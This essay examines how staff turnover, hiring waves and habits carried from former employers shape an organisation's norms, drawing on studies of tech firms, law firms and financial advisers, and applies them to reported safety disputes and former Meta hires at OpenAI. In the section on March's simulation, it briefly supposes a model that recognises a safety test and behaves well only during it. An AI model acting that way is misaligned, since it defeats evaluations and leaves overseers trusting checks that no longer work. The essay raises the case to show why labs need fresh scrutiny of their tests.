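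Attrition can either preserve a lab's norms or speed up a change in them. While the founding cohort's norms prevail, the people who leave because they feel out of place are those who find the lab too slow. If managers begin to reward speed, cautious staff feel out of place instead, and as they leave, the lab becomes less comfortable for the cautious people who remain. The formula above leaves out this effect, so it probably understates how far a change of managers could shift the average.

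Schneider's theory doesn't predict which norms a lab will have, and greater similarity among staff isn't necessarily good for safety. If everyone at a lab worries about the same catastrophe, they may overlook a different one.

### When young technology firms changed course

*Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) offers some evidence from real firms about who leaves after such a change. The researchers studied Silicon Valley technology companies, most of them no more than ten years old, in fields such as software, semiconductors and biotechnology. They asked founders what model they had originally had in mind for organising the company, and asked current chief executives what model they had in mind now. They compared the answers with staff turnover between 1991 and 1995 at the 101 firms that supplied usable figures.

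Baron and colleagues define an employment model as a leader's ideas about what keeps people at the firm, how to coordinate their work and how to choose recruits. They found five common combinations of these ideas. In the "commitment" model, staff feel they belong to something like a family, and the firm hires for cultural fit. In the "star" model, the firm hires elite people for their potential, gives them interesting work and leaves them alone to do it. The "engineering" model, the most common in Silicon Valley, relies on challenging work, specific skills and control by peers. A "bureaucracy" relies on formal procedures, and in an "autocracy" people work for money under the boss's direct supervision.

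Firms whose employment model had changed lost more staff. Baron and colleagues analyzed the square root of the annual turnover rate, which in their simplest analysis rose by 0.66 for each of the model's three elements that had changed. They equate a change in all three with 3.92 percentage points of extra turnover, but this is too low because they squared the difference between two square roots. Squaring each prediction separately gives turnover of about 7% a year in a firm that kept its model and 21% in a firm that changed all three elements. The association remained after they controlled for firm size, age, industry and other characteristics.

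Differences of this size add up quickly. Baron and colleagues calculate that a firm that loses 13% of its staff each year, the average in their sample, still has 57% of an original cohort after four years. With annual losses of 26%, just under 30% remain.

The evidence suggests that the people leaving were more likely to be long-serving staff than recent recruits who had expected the old model and found the new one. For each element of the model that had changed, the share of employees with at least five years' service was about 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share with six months or less was about five points higher, even after allowing for the firm's recent turnover. Baron and colleagues call this "old guard disenchantment". They treat the result as exploratory because they knew how long the remaining staff had served but not who had left.

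Leaving the commitment or star model seemed especially disruptive. These two models may be the closest matches for labs that began as groups of researchers with a shared mission, although Baron and colleagues didn't study any AI labs. Some of their comparisons also rest on very few companies. For example, only one firm in the turnover analysis had moved from the star model to bureaucracy.

Baron and colleagues also couldn't date the changes in employment model, so some firms may have changed models because people were already leaving. Founders may have misremembered their original plans. Firms that replaced their chief executive had higher turnover, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for changes in employment model. That result makes them more confident that the change of model came before the departures.

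That result also qualifies the worked example, which depends on the norm that managers promote, because a new manager may promote the old norm. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) compares the two kinds of change directly and argues that a new employment model destabilises a young firm more than an outside chief executive does. A Stanford GSB summary of the research (2007) reports that a new leader alone didn't significantly raise a firm's risk of failure. So an outsider who takes over a lab's product division might change little if they keep its launch reviews, promotion rules and hiring criteria, while a founder who stays in charge but replaces all three might lose much of the founding cohort. The research didn't measure caution, though, so how the remaining staff would behave is a guess.

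### What newcomers can teach a firm

The founding cohort may be wrong, although the discussion so far has treated its norms as something to preserve. March (1991) used a simulation in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* to examine how a firm's shared beliefs become more or less accurate as people join, learn and leave.

March represented reality as 30 facts, each of which could be 1 or −1. Fifty employees each began with a random set of beliefs about them, some right, some wrong and some blank. The firm had a "code", its body of accepted beliefs, which began blank. In each round, employees who disagreed with the code about a fact switched to the code's position with a fixed probability, the rate of socialization. The code moved towards the majority view of those employees who had more facts right than the code did. March ran each version 80 times.

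Employees and the code eventually agreed on everything, but sometimes on false beliefs. Slow socialization led to more accurate beliefs because the code could learn only from people who disagreed with it, and fast socialization converted those people before the code had learned what they knew. The best results came when staff were slow to adopt the code and the code was quick to learn from them. For any given average speed, a mix of fast and slow learners also did better than staff who all learned at the same rate.

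March then let people leave and replaced them with recruits who had random beliefs. Turnover made the code less accurate when socialization was slow, but a moderate amount made it more accurate when socialization was fast. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, so the improvement came from their variety. Most of what long-serving staff knew was already in the code. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later simulation that adds more features of real organisations to March's, also found that low turnover helps and partly offsets the harm from strong socialization.

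Newcomers mattered most when reality kept changing. In one comparison, March gave each fact a 2% chance of reversing in every round. With no turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to the level of chance, because everyone had come to agree and nobody was left to notice the changes. With 10% turnover per round, the code stayed moderately accurate throughout.

This result could well apply to AI labs, because their field changes fast. Suppose everyone at a lab believes that a certain test reliably detects dangerous behaviour. This was true of last year's models, but the newest model can recognise the test and behaves well only while it lasts. Staff who learned to trust the test may keep trusting it, but a recruit who never did might ask how anyone knows that it still works. Whether the others would listen is a separate question, which psychologists have studied in experiments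 with small groups.

In the worked example, strong socialization and careful selection protected a cautious norm from a wave of recruits. But in March's simulation they make the firm's beliefs less accurate, and he notes that choosing recruits who are close to the code would greatly reduce the benefit of turnover. A lab might try to screen applicants for their willingness to delay a launch while leaving them free to disagree about which dangers are real. An interviewer may not be able to separate the two, because someone who thinks a danger is imaginary will rarely want to delay a launch by three weeks because of it.

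March's simulation makes it easier for newcomers to change a firm's norms than it would be in a real lab. The firm updates its code only from employees whose beliefs are more accurate than the code, which assumes the firm can identify those employees. People deciding on a launch usually can't. One recruit may tell them the test is worthless and another that it is excessive, with little to show which of them is right. A norm about caution is also partly a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and no fact settles that in the way March's model requires.

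March also generated each recruit's beliefs at random, so they were independent of each other in a way that real recruits' beliefs may not be. If people bring ideas about launches and testing from their last employer, a lab that takes a fifth of its staff from one company will get much less variety in beliefs than the number of newcomers suggests.

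## Do people carry an old employer's habits into a new job?

Researchers use the term "imprint" for an employer's lasting influence on how someone works. People learn in a job what good work looks like and when to stop and ask, and they may keep those assumptions after they move. If imprinting is strong, the 630 or so former Meta employees at OpenAI brought shared assumptions about launches and testing, but if it is weak, they may have little in common except having worked at Meta.

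Imprinting is hard to measure because people choose their employers. Suppose an engineer leaves a careless firm for a lab and is careless there too. The old firm may have taught them to be careless, or they may have joined it because its ways already suited them.

### Misconduct that spread after mergers

The most direct evidence on how habits spread to new colleagues comes from a study of financial advisers in the United States (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018). *Is Fraud Contagious?* counts an adviser as having committed misconduct if a customer made a substantiated complaint, usually about something that amounts to civil fraud, such as trading without the client's permission or trading excessively to earn commission.

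Dishonest advisers tend to work together, so a simple comparison of colleagues would show similar conduct even if none influenced the others. Gerken calls this the "birds of a feather" explanation in the University of Kentucky's *Gatton Prof Finds Financial Fraud Can Be Contagious*. A merger helps rule it out because it gives people new colleagues they did not choose.

Suppose firm A buys firm B, and both have branches in Atlanta and Boston. Firm B's Atlanta advisers have a history of misconduct, while everyone else has a clean record. After the merger, firm A's Atlanta advisers share an office with the offenders, while its Boston advisers share one with colleagues who have clean records. Both groups went through the same merger, so the reasons for the merger can't explain a difference between them. If misconduct then rises more among firm A's Atlanta advisers, their new colleagues are the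 likely cause.

Dimmock and colleagues found that, after a merger, advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a history of it. They measured the new colleagues' record before the merger, so the adviser can't have influenced it. The effect was about the same size for staff of the buying firm as for staff of the acquired firm.

The increase is small in absolute terms. The 2015 draft of Dimmock, Gerken and Graham's *Is Fraud Contagious?* covers 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011 and gives the effect as 38%. It reports that 1.8% of advisers in the merging firms committed fraud in the three years after a merger. From that base, a 37% increase would mean about seven more offenders per thousand advisers. Nearly everyone who met dishonest colleagues still had no substantiated complaint, though some frauds presumably went unnoticed.

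The draft also describes a check in which the researchers assigned advisers at random to branches of their own merged firm and repeated the analysis 5,000 times. None of the random versions produced an effect even half as large as the real one. The result also held when they compared branches of the same firm in the same county. Advisers from the larger of two merging branches seemed to influence those from the smaller one more than the other way round, but this finding was only marginally significant.

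Leaving supervisors out of the data made almost no difference, and a new supervisor's own record had no significant effect. Ordinary colleagues had their own influence on the advisers, unlike in the previous section's worked example, where staff moved only towards their managers' views.

The same data show that individuals' conduct tends to persist. Among advisers who had committed fraud in the three years before a merger, 15% committed fraud in the three years after it, compared with 1.65% of other advisers. That difference is much larger than the effect of new colleagues. But it doesn't show where the offenders learned their habits, and some of them stayed at the same desk throughout. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) lists co-workers, individual characteristics and the firm itself among the influences on advisers' misconduct.

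After regulators expelled the brokerage Stratton Oakmont from the industry, many of its advisers moved to other firms, where their new colleagues soon began committing similar frauds, according to the 2015 draft. FINRA, the industry's regulator, places extra requirements on any firm that employs a significant number of people from disciplined firms.

In an article published by the American Association for Physician Leadership, the researchers write that honest colleagues rarely improve dishonest ones to the same degree, and that bad behaviour appears easier to learn than good. This may be because advisers learn from each other how to profit from misconduct without getting caught, while honesty offers no comparable reward. We don't know whether haste spreads more easily than caution in an AI lab, but shipping early can bring bonuses and promotions, which waiting usually doesn't.

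### Experience that helps and hinders

Most habits people bring to a new job are ordinary ways of working, not misconduct. Dokko, Wilk and Rothbard (2008), in *Unpacking Prior Experience*, studied such habits in the call centres of a large American insurance company. They had usable records for 771 applicants, of whom the company had hired 197. Data on the rejected applicants let them correct for the company's choice of whom to hire.

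Managers at the company had noticed that recruits from other insurers often did badly. For instance, adjusters at many insurers haggle with customers over the size of a claim, but this company charged high prices and competed on service, so it didn't want haggling. When a customer complained about a late appraiser, one recruit gave the customer the appraiser's phone number. His manager thought he should have called the appraiser himself and "read him the riot act".

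Dokko and colleagues could separate skill from performance because the company rated each employee's skills once a year and rated their job performance in a different exercise. People with more experience in the same occupation had better skills, and better skills went with better performance. But among people with equal skills, those with more experience performed worse.

The two effects were almost equal in size, so experience had no significant overall relationship with performance. By the published coefficients, one standard deviation more experience raised performance by about 0.10 points on a six-point scale through better skills, and lowered it by about 0.12 points in other ways. Florida State University's later *Work experience poor predictor of future job performance* (2019) similarly reports only a very small link between recruits' earlier experience and their performance in a new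 organisation.

The researchers inferred these habits from the part of the effect that skill could not explain, without observing them directly. They then looked for signs that the inference was right. Experience in unrelated occupations carried no penalty. The penalty was smaller for employees whose supervisors called them adaptable and for those who felt they fitted the company's culture. People who changed jobs often did not account for the penalty.

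Dokko and colleagues also expected the penalty to shrink as people spent longer at the company, but they found no evidence that it did. The employees had worked there for four years on average. If assumptions about good work last that long, a lab can't rely on time alone to change them.

They argue that old habits cause the most trouble when a new job looks like the old one but works differently. This could happen with a product launch at an AI lab. A manager from a consumer app company may count on being able to withdraw a product that goes wrong, which works for an app and often for a chatbot. But if the lab publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, the lab can't take them back. A manager who had never launched anything would have less skill, but might be quicker to ask what happens if something goes wrong.

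### Founders who copy their old firm

Any imprint from an old employer should be easier to see in founders, who can build its routines into a new firm, than in insurance adjusters, who have to work within rules that other people set. Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, traced 513 law firms in Silicon Valley from 1946 to 1996. Lawyers who had recently worked at another firm in the area founded 137 of them.

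Phillips compared these firms with their "parents" on the areas of law they practised and the number of junior lawyers per partner. Firms whose founders had been name partners, the senior lawyers after whom a firm is named, resembled their parents most. Firms founded by ordinary partners and firms founded by junior lawyers resembled their parents less, and these two groups did not differ from each other. This fits the idea that people copy an employer most when they helped to run it.

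Bad routines may also pass to a new firm. Going by the coefficient in Phillips' fullest analysis, firms whose parent had recently failed were about twice as likely to fail in any given year as other offspring firms. He notes that their founders may have inherited poor routines, or may have left with few clients and little money. He could rule out the possibility that the split itself had caused both firms to fail, because the extra failures were not concentrated in the new firms' early years.

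Nineteen of the new firms had founders who came from different firms. These seemed more likely to fail than the others, perhaps because the founders had to agree on whose way of working to use, but the evidence is weak with so few cases. Meta's superintelligence team, whose members also came from several employers, might face the same difficulty.

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so by Phillips' reasoning the company probably began with some of OpenAI's routines, whatever the founders thought of OpenAI's judgement. His results are much weaker evidence about someone who joins an existing lab as its two-thousandth employee. They also concern firms' structure and survival, not how lawyers weighed risks.

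### How quickly newcomers start to sound like their colleagues

In *Enculturation Trajectories*, Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues (2018) offer the most detailed evidence of people adapting to a new employer. They analyzed 10.2 million emails that 601 employees of a mid-sized American technology company sent each other over five years. A program sorted the words into 64 categories, such as pronouns, negations and swear words, which reflect a person's style more than the subject of the email. Swearing was the most important category at this company.

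For each employee and month, the researchers compared the mix of categories in the emails the person sent (O) with the mix in those they received (I). They took the average of the two mixes (M) and calculated how far each was from it:

JS = ½ Σ O log₂(O/M) + ½ Σ I log₂(I/M)

The sums run over all the categories. JS is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no categories in common. Cultural fit is the negative logarithm of JS, so it rises as the mixes become more alike.

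Suppose there are only two categories, negations and everything else. Negations make up 10% of what a newcomer writes and 30% of what colleagues write back, which gives a JS of about 0.047. If the newcomer's share rises to 20%, JS falls to about 0.010.

New employees started with below-average fit and reached the company average by the end of their first year. An employee with very low fit had a 46% chance of being forced out within three years, four times the chance for someone with median fit. But people who arrived with low fit and adapted quickly were less likely to lose their jobs than people who arrived with high fit and adapted slowly.

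This seems encouraging for a lab that wants to preserve its norms, but it is hard to reconcile with the insurance company, where the harm from old habits did not fade. One possible explanation is that people change how they write sooner than they change their idea of good work. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they observed behaviour, not beliefs, and that some people only pretend to fit in. A newcomer to a lab could talk about safety exactly as their colleagues do and still expect to release products as quickly as they did in their old job.

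Their measure also compares people with those they write to, many of whom may also be new during a hiring wave. If former Meta employees mostly emailed each other, they would all score well without having adopted anything from OpenAI.

### Are people from finance less honest?

The study of advisers shows that misconduct spreads within finance. Everyone in it worked in that industry, so it can't show whether misconduct is more common there than elsewhere, or whether recruits from banks and trading firms bring a looser ethic with them, as some people expect.

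The best-known test is an experiment by Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*. They asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, which nobody could check. Each winning toss could earn them about $20. Beforehand, half answered questions about their work at the bank and the other half about everyday matters such as watching television.

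The second group reported 51.6% winning tosses, close to the 50% that chance would produce. Those who had just been thinking about their jobs reported 58.2%. If half of their tosses really won, they reported about one losing toss in six as a win. People from other industries did not become less honest when the researchers reminded them of their work.

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo repeated the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and published the results in 2019 as *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*. Reminding these bankers of their work did not make them significantly less honest. The original researchers replied that the banks willing to take part might not be typical. Both results may also be correct, with the difference due to the banks. Either way, the 2014 result is not a safe basis for a claim about bankers in general.

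Even if the first result is right, it does little to support the fear about recruits. The bankers who hadn't been reminded of their jobs were almost entirely honest. This suggests that the bank's culture affected how they behaved when they thought of themselves as bankers, rather than that they simply had low standards. Someone who leaves a bank for an AI lab leaves most of those reminders behind, unless many former colleagues come too. Neither experiment followed people into a new industry.

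### Applying this to AI labs

The evidence from insurance and law firms is the easiest to apply to labs because it concerns ordinary ways of working. A product manager from a big technology company will probably bring that company's way of running launches, and a senior one can probably get the lab to adopt it. The study of advisers adds that colleagues without any authority can influence each other. None of these studies estimates how much a lab's launch decisions would change.

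The 37% figure in particular should not be applied to caution. An adviser who trades a client's money to earn commission is breaking a rule, and probably knows it. An engineer who wants to ship after an ambiguous safety test may sincerely believe that the danger is small, and may be right. Better evidence could change the engineer's mind. Misconduct also leaves a record because customers complain, but nobody files a complaint when a lab releases a model three weeks early and nothing bad happens.

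The advisers got new colleagues through a merger, but most lab staff applied for their jobs, and some wanted to get away from how their old company worked. Arthur Conmy, for example, left Google for Anthropic to work on AI safety, while someone else may have left because Google released products too slowly.

Srivastava and colleagues' study of employee emails offers some support for this. Employees who later resigned at first adapted as well as those who stayed, but from about halfway through their time at the company, their writing became less and less like their colleagues'. If people who resign from Meta or Google have drifted away from their employer in the same way, those who join a lab are not typical of the company they left.

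## What has been reported about old and new staff at OpenAI?

OpenAI's staff disagreed about the company's purpose long before it began hiring hundreds of people. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, the journalist Karen Hao recalls an early joke that every employee would give a different answer if asked what they were trying to do. Hao's *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book on OpenAI, calls one group of employees the "Safety clan". Many of them were early followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and counts rogue AI among the main threats to humanity's survival.

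### Disputes before ChatGPT

The most serious early dispute led to the founding of Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who had joined OpenAI in 2016, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. According to Hao, they disagreed fundamentally with Sam Altman and other executives over how seriously to take the risk that AI could devastate civilisation. Amodei also distrusted Altman. He thought Altman had been secretive about a deal with Microsoft and tended to tell people whatever would win their agreement.

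Amodei's notes from the time support part of this. Tech Brew, summarizing documents in a New Yorker investigation, reports that he wanted OpenAI's charter to include a "merge and assist" clause. If a rival came closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely, OpenAI would have to stop competing and give the rival its resources. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. The clause was Amodei's main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019.

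Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey gives more weight to personal conflict. In her account, which The Decoder relays, Amodei tried to keep co-founder Greg Brockman away from work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models that preceded ChatGPT. He also felt that others got the recognition and the important meetings, including one with Barack Obama. Summarizing Hagey's investigation in *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, Harvey (2026) describes a personal falling-out that turned into an ideological split. Whichever came first, the main people involved belonged to the founding cohort, so mass hiring can't explain the dispute.

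After the split, OpenAI hired newcomers who were probably more worried about catastrophe than the average employee. Hao reports that money and recruits poured into AI safety research in 2021 and 2022. Funding from sources linked to effective altruism passed $100 million in each of those years, more than double the average of the previous seven years. Online forums encouraged people who worried about AI to take jobs at the labs that seemed to need watching, including OpenAI. These recruits "restocked" the Safety clan, in Hao's word, while others joined Anthropic. She doesn't say how many there were, but hiring them may have made OpenAI more cautious.

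Hao also points out that much of OpenAI's commercial success grew out of safety research. The researchers who studied how models improve with size, or who trained them on people's feedback, often gave safety as their reason, and their results made ChatGPT possible. Some of them later felt that Altman had used their work against its purpose.

### The commercial hiring wave and Altman's dismissal

The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, about a year into the hiring wave that brought in product, sales and marketing staff. The Information reported, citing people with knowledge of the situation, that employees had been arguing beforehand about whether the company was developing AI safely enough. According to a transcript of a staff meeting after the dismissal, at least two employees asked Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and board member, whether the dismissal amounted to a "coup" or a "hostile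 takeover". The transcript makes this detail better sourced than most of what outsiders know about OpenAI.

Fortune (2025) names Sutskever and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, among the executives who reportedly had doubts about Altman's suitability. Most staff seem to have disagreed with the board. Hundreds of employees and managers threatened to quit unless Altman came back, and he returned within days. OpenAI had at most about 1,000 employees at the time, so those who joined before ChatGPT and those who joined after it were probably on the same side.

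Detailed accounts of that week depend on a few people. For example, an Atlantic article by Hao and Charlie Warzel drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, as Tech Policy Press notes. Ten people can describe an argument in detail, but they are too few to show how opinion divided across the company.

### The departures of safety researchers in 2024

Goldman suggests that a clash between early and newer staff lay behind some of OpenAI's troubles in May 2024, when Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. This appears to be her own interpretation, since none of the employees she quotes blames the newcomers. Daniel Newman, an outside analyst she quotes, saw "stress fractures" from extremely fast growth and thought some of the company's troubles were common in start-ups growing at that speed.

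The people who left mostly blamed the leadership. Besides his remark about "shiny products", Leike wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders, according to Fortune (2025). Goldman also mentions leaks that the company had failed to give Leike's Superalignment team the computing power it was promised. Gretchen Krueger instead suggested that OpenAI was sowing division among its ethics, safety and governance teams, which would make it harder for them to hold the company to account.

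The only published count of the departures comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left by August. Besides Sutskever and Leike, it names eight people who had left, including John Schulman, another co-founder. Kokotajlo gave these figures months after he quit, so he presumably relied partly on friends who were still there.

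If Kokotajlo's count is right, nearly half of the group of 30 left within several months. By comparison, Baron and colleagues' results imply annual turnover of about 21% at young technology firms that changed every element of their employment model. In a group of 30, a few friends leaving together could change the percentage a lot, but Kokotajlo said the exits weren't coordinated and that people were "individually giving up".

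Kokotajlo suspected that many of the others who left shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready for the consequences. He described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research on AGI's risks, and said that communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what was appropriate to publish. This is one of the few reports of non-research staff directly affecting safety work. Kokotajlo doesn't say whether those staff were new, although a fast-growing company will usually have hired many of them recently.

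Goldman mentions several senior arrivals in the same period: Sarah Friar as chief financial officer, Kevin Weil as chief product officer and Irina Kofman, a former Meta executive, as head of strategic initiatives. Yet Kokotajlo said his worries began before the board dismissed Altman, and he thought that Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power" since then. On his account, the lab became less cautious under these two men, both co-founders.

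He also offered the explanation that what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives. This could apply even if nobody arrived with careless habits. A larger commercial staff could change the majority view, and incentives could change everyone's mind, including that of a safety researcher whose shares had become valuable.

OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial. It had set up a safety and security committee in May and added Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board in August. Kokotajlo acknowledged that some members of the dissolved Superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. Platformer judged in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (June 2024) that most employees seemed content and that jobs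 at OpenAI were still highly sought after.

Whether the departures made OpenAI less safe also depends on whether the researchers who left were worrying about the right things. Goldman cites Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, three prominent AI researchers who thought the safety community exaggerated AI's threat to humanity. In their view, OpenAI lost people who were cautious about an unlikely danger. Defenders of those who left could reply that the same work produced some of the best methods for stopping existing models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons.

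### Kevin Weil's memo

Shortly after joining OpenAI in 2024, Weil wrote a long memo aimed at getting ChatGPT to a billion weekly users. He also wanted it to pass the "toothbrush test", meaning people would use it every day. Parekh quotes The Information's report that some executives, including Murati, disliked the memo. They thought OpenAI should build a good product that would attract users, and that simply aiming for more users was the wrong strategy.

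This is the clearest reported case of an established leader objecting to a goal proposed by a former Meta executive. One former employee described the objection, and may or may not have discussed it with Murati. Murati left that September, but the report does not connect her departure with the memo.

The disagreement was about how to build a successful product. A team aiming for a billion users could still delay a release for three weeks after an ambiguous safety test, which a team that cared only about quality could skip. But a target for user numbers makes the downside of delay easy to see. If growth is behind plan in March, a product manager can say how many sign-ups a postponed launch will lose, while the safety researcher asking for more time can seldom quantify what the extra tests will prevent.

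The toothbrush test came from Larry Page, a former chief executive of Google, so colleagues who saw Weil's memo as typical of Meta were objecting in part to an idea from another company. People in Silicon Valley move between the big firms so often that it is hard to tell which habits came from which employer.

### The survey and the worries about Meta

Most public information about tension over former Meta staff at OpenAI comes from the October 2025 article in The Information that counted about 630 of them. At the start of 2025, as some employees grumbled about the hiring, an employee-led task force circulated a survey about whether OpenAI's culture was becoming too much like Meta's. The task force later broadened the survey to cover big technology companies in general.

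The survey asked whether staff had worked in big tech, what was good and bad about the culture there, and whether any of it was reappearing at OpenAI. One current employee described the survey to The Information, which published no results. The answers would be useful because they could show whether people from Meta saw the same changes as their colleagues. But employees can notice that meetings feel like Meta's without knowing whether OpenAI has become more willing to take risks.

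The task force may have widened the survey because it realized that focusing on Meta was too narrow when Google had probably supplied more recruits, or because it wanted to avoid singling out colleagues. In either case, the worry was evidently about more than one former employer.

At her first all-hands meeting as chief executive of applications, in the summer of 2025, Fidji Simo acknowledged that she and many others had come from Meta, according to two current employees. She said she didn't want to repeat her time there and intended to do things differently at OpenAI. The Information reports that this did not reassure everyone in the audience. Her promise was at least plausible, since people who have worked at Meta know its mistakes better than most, but any new executive in her position would have said the same.

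After speaking to seven current and former employees about OpenAI's strategy, The Information concluded that some recent initiatives resembled the tactics Meta had used to grow. One of two products that caused particular concern was Sora, a video app and social network that OpenAI released in September 2025. Two current employees said that colleagues had questioned in company meetings and on Slack whether Sora was the right direction. Some feared that OpenAI wasn't equipped for the problems of a social network, such as moderating comments and messages.

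According to one current employee, Altman replied on Slack that Sora didn't necessarily bring superintelligence closer, but that people would still want fun, light-hearted content in a world with superintelligence. Meta had been telling potential recruits something similar, and it launched its own feed of AI videos days before Sora came out. The resemblance could have come from shared staff or from competition for the same users.

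Three current employees said that colleagues were also worried about the company's softening attitude to advertising. Altman had once called adverts a "last resort", but in October 2025 he said on a podcast that he found them "somewhat distasteful but not a nonstarter" and praised those on Instagram. Two employees said Simo had told a company meeting that OpenAI was looking at how advertising could benefit users. Some employees argued in favour of adverts, citing a finding from OpenAI's focus groups that some users already assumed sponsors influenced ChatGPT's answers.

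Many of those who complained about the arrivals from Meta were probably fairly new themselves, so the tension wasn't necessarily between the founding cohort and newcomers. Parekh puts OpenAI's staff two years earlier at about 500, and LeadGenius had examined the backgrounds of 736 employees in early 2023. On either figure, at least three-quarters of the roughly 3,000 people there in October 2025 had joined since.

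A spokesperson told The Information that OpenAI hires for "diverse perspectives" and welcomes "open debate". The survey and the complaints on Slack are consistent with the claim about open debate, since employees could evidently raise these concerns openly. The Information also noted that OpenAI could hardly avoid hiring from Meta, because few other people know how to build products for an audience as large as Facebook's.

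In an interview quoted by 404 Media, Altman said that OpenAI could do a lot to increase growth or revenue in the short term that would conflict with its long-term goals, and that "sometimes we do get tempted". As an example of restraint, he said the company hadn't put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. About two months later, he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica and was surprised by the strong reaction.

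### Calvin French-Owen's account

Calvin French-Owen, a software engineer who had co-founded the data company Segment, worked at OpenAI from May 2024 until June 2025. He published *Reflections on OpenAI* under his own name in July 2025, which makes his account easier to assess than the anonymous ones. He left on good terms and said he might return, so he had some reason to be kind. He also did not see OpenAI firsthand before the hiring wave, and he calls his essay a "little window" into a big place.

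The company had just over 1,000 employees when he joined and more than 3,000 a year later, very close to the tripling in the earlier worked example. By then, about 70% of his colleagues had arrived after him.

French-Owen writes that "everything breaks" at that speed, including communication, reporting lines and hiring. He also says that employees' goals and viewpoints differ according to how long they have been there and which part of the company they work in. Longer-serving people are more likely to see OpenAI as a research lab or a "non-profit for good". This is the most direct first-hand support for a difference between cohorts at OpenAI, but it is a general impression. Tenure and role also overlap, because the early staff were mostly researchers and many later recruits worked on products and sales, so some of the difference between cohorts may come from their roles.

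He confirms that many engineers came from Meta, and he cites OpenAI's in-house version of TAO, a Meta data system, as an example of what they brought. Other core parts of the infrastructure also reminded him of Meta. These similarities fit the research on imprinting. He thought most of the infrastructure staff from Meta were very good. He also thought OpenAI's position resembled Meta's early years, because it had a hugely popular consumer app, young infrastructure and a wish to move quickly. Those conditions might have pushed OpenAI towards similar solutions whoever it hired.

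He writes that about 17 people built Codex, a coding agent, in seven weeks, often working until midnight and through most weekends. The night before the launch, five of them stayed up until four in the morning to deploy the code. He doesn't mention safety testing in this part of the essay, though some may have taken place. He presents the speed as part of OpenAI's own "launching spirit" rather than something people from Meta had introduced.

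Small groups at OpenAI often started projects without asking permission, and the team that planned to do the work usually made the technical decisions. Newcomers could therefore have a lot of influence without senior posts. Thousands of new engineers would matter less in a company where a committee of founders made every decision.

French-Owen disputes the impression that OpenAI had stopped caring about safety. He writes that many people were developing safety systems, although the company published little of their work. They concentrated on what he calls practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm, political manipulation and help with making bioweapons. Fewer people worked on theoretical risks, such as AI systems that seek power or rapidly improve themselves.

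This account may be compatible with Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker documents, which said OpenAI closed most of its safety teams. The company could have lost many of the researchers who studied how to control future AI while hiring more people to prevent misuse of current products. Its safety staff could then have grown even as fewer people worried about the danger that had led Kokotajlo to quit. Fortune reported that by January 2025 the researcher Steven Adler had also left and was calling the race to AGI a risky gamble.

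French-Owen attributes about 70% of leaders' departures to the company's growth, because almost every leader was doing a very different job from two or three years earlier. The percentage is a guess, but the explanation is reasonable. Somebody who enjoyed leading 20 researchers may not want to manage 300 people, whatever they think of their new colleagues or the company's attitude to risk. French-Owen also noticed that OpenAI was hiring more senior leaders from outside, which he generally favoured.

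### Zoë Hitzig's resignation

In February 2026 the researcher Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation in a New York Times essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." She objected to OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. According to Scripps News, she argued that people had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and careers, and that advertising based on this information could give OpenAI reasons to influence them in ways nobody yet understood. She thought the company might already be eroding its principles to keep people using the product. OpenAI did not respond to Scripps News' request for comment.

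Hitzig compares OpenAI's business with Facebook's. In the passages that Scripps News quotes, she blames the incentives created by advertising and doesn't mention colleagues who had worked at Meta. If a team's bonus depends on advertising revenue, its members will probably pay attention to how long people spend in the app, even if they never worked at Meta.

Her resignation shows that at least one employee took the worries reported in 2025 seriously enough to leave, but not whether people who joined earlier were more likely to share them.

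### Advertising and catastrophic risk

Almost all the reported unease about former Meta staff concerns advertising, social features and growth. This isn't evidence that they would rush the release of a dangerous model, because views about advertising are a poor guide to views about catastrophic risk. Someone who hates adverts in ChatGPT may think that talk of AI escaping human control is science fiction, while someone else may welcome the adverts because the revenue would make it easier to hold back a dangerous model.

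Engineers and computing power that go to a video app aren't available for safety research, and Leike's team was reportedly short of computing power even before Simo arrived. A company that depends on people using its products every day may also get into the habit of releasing products quickly and correcting them afterwards, even when a mistake would be hard to undo.

Experience at Meta might also make some recruits more careful. Employees feared that OpenAI was unprepared for the abuse that occurs on social networks, and people who had spent years dealing with it at Facebook would be well placed to help. They may remember what happened when a feature launched before the moderators were ready. No published account shows how many of the 630 had done this work.

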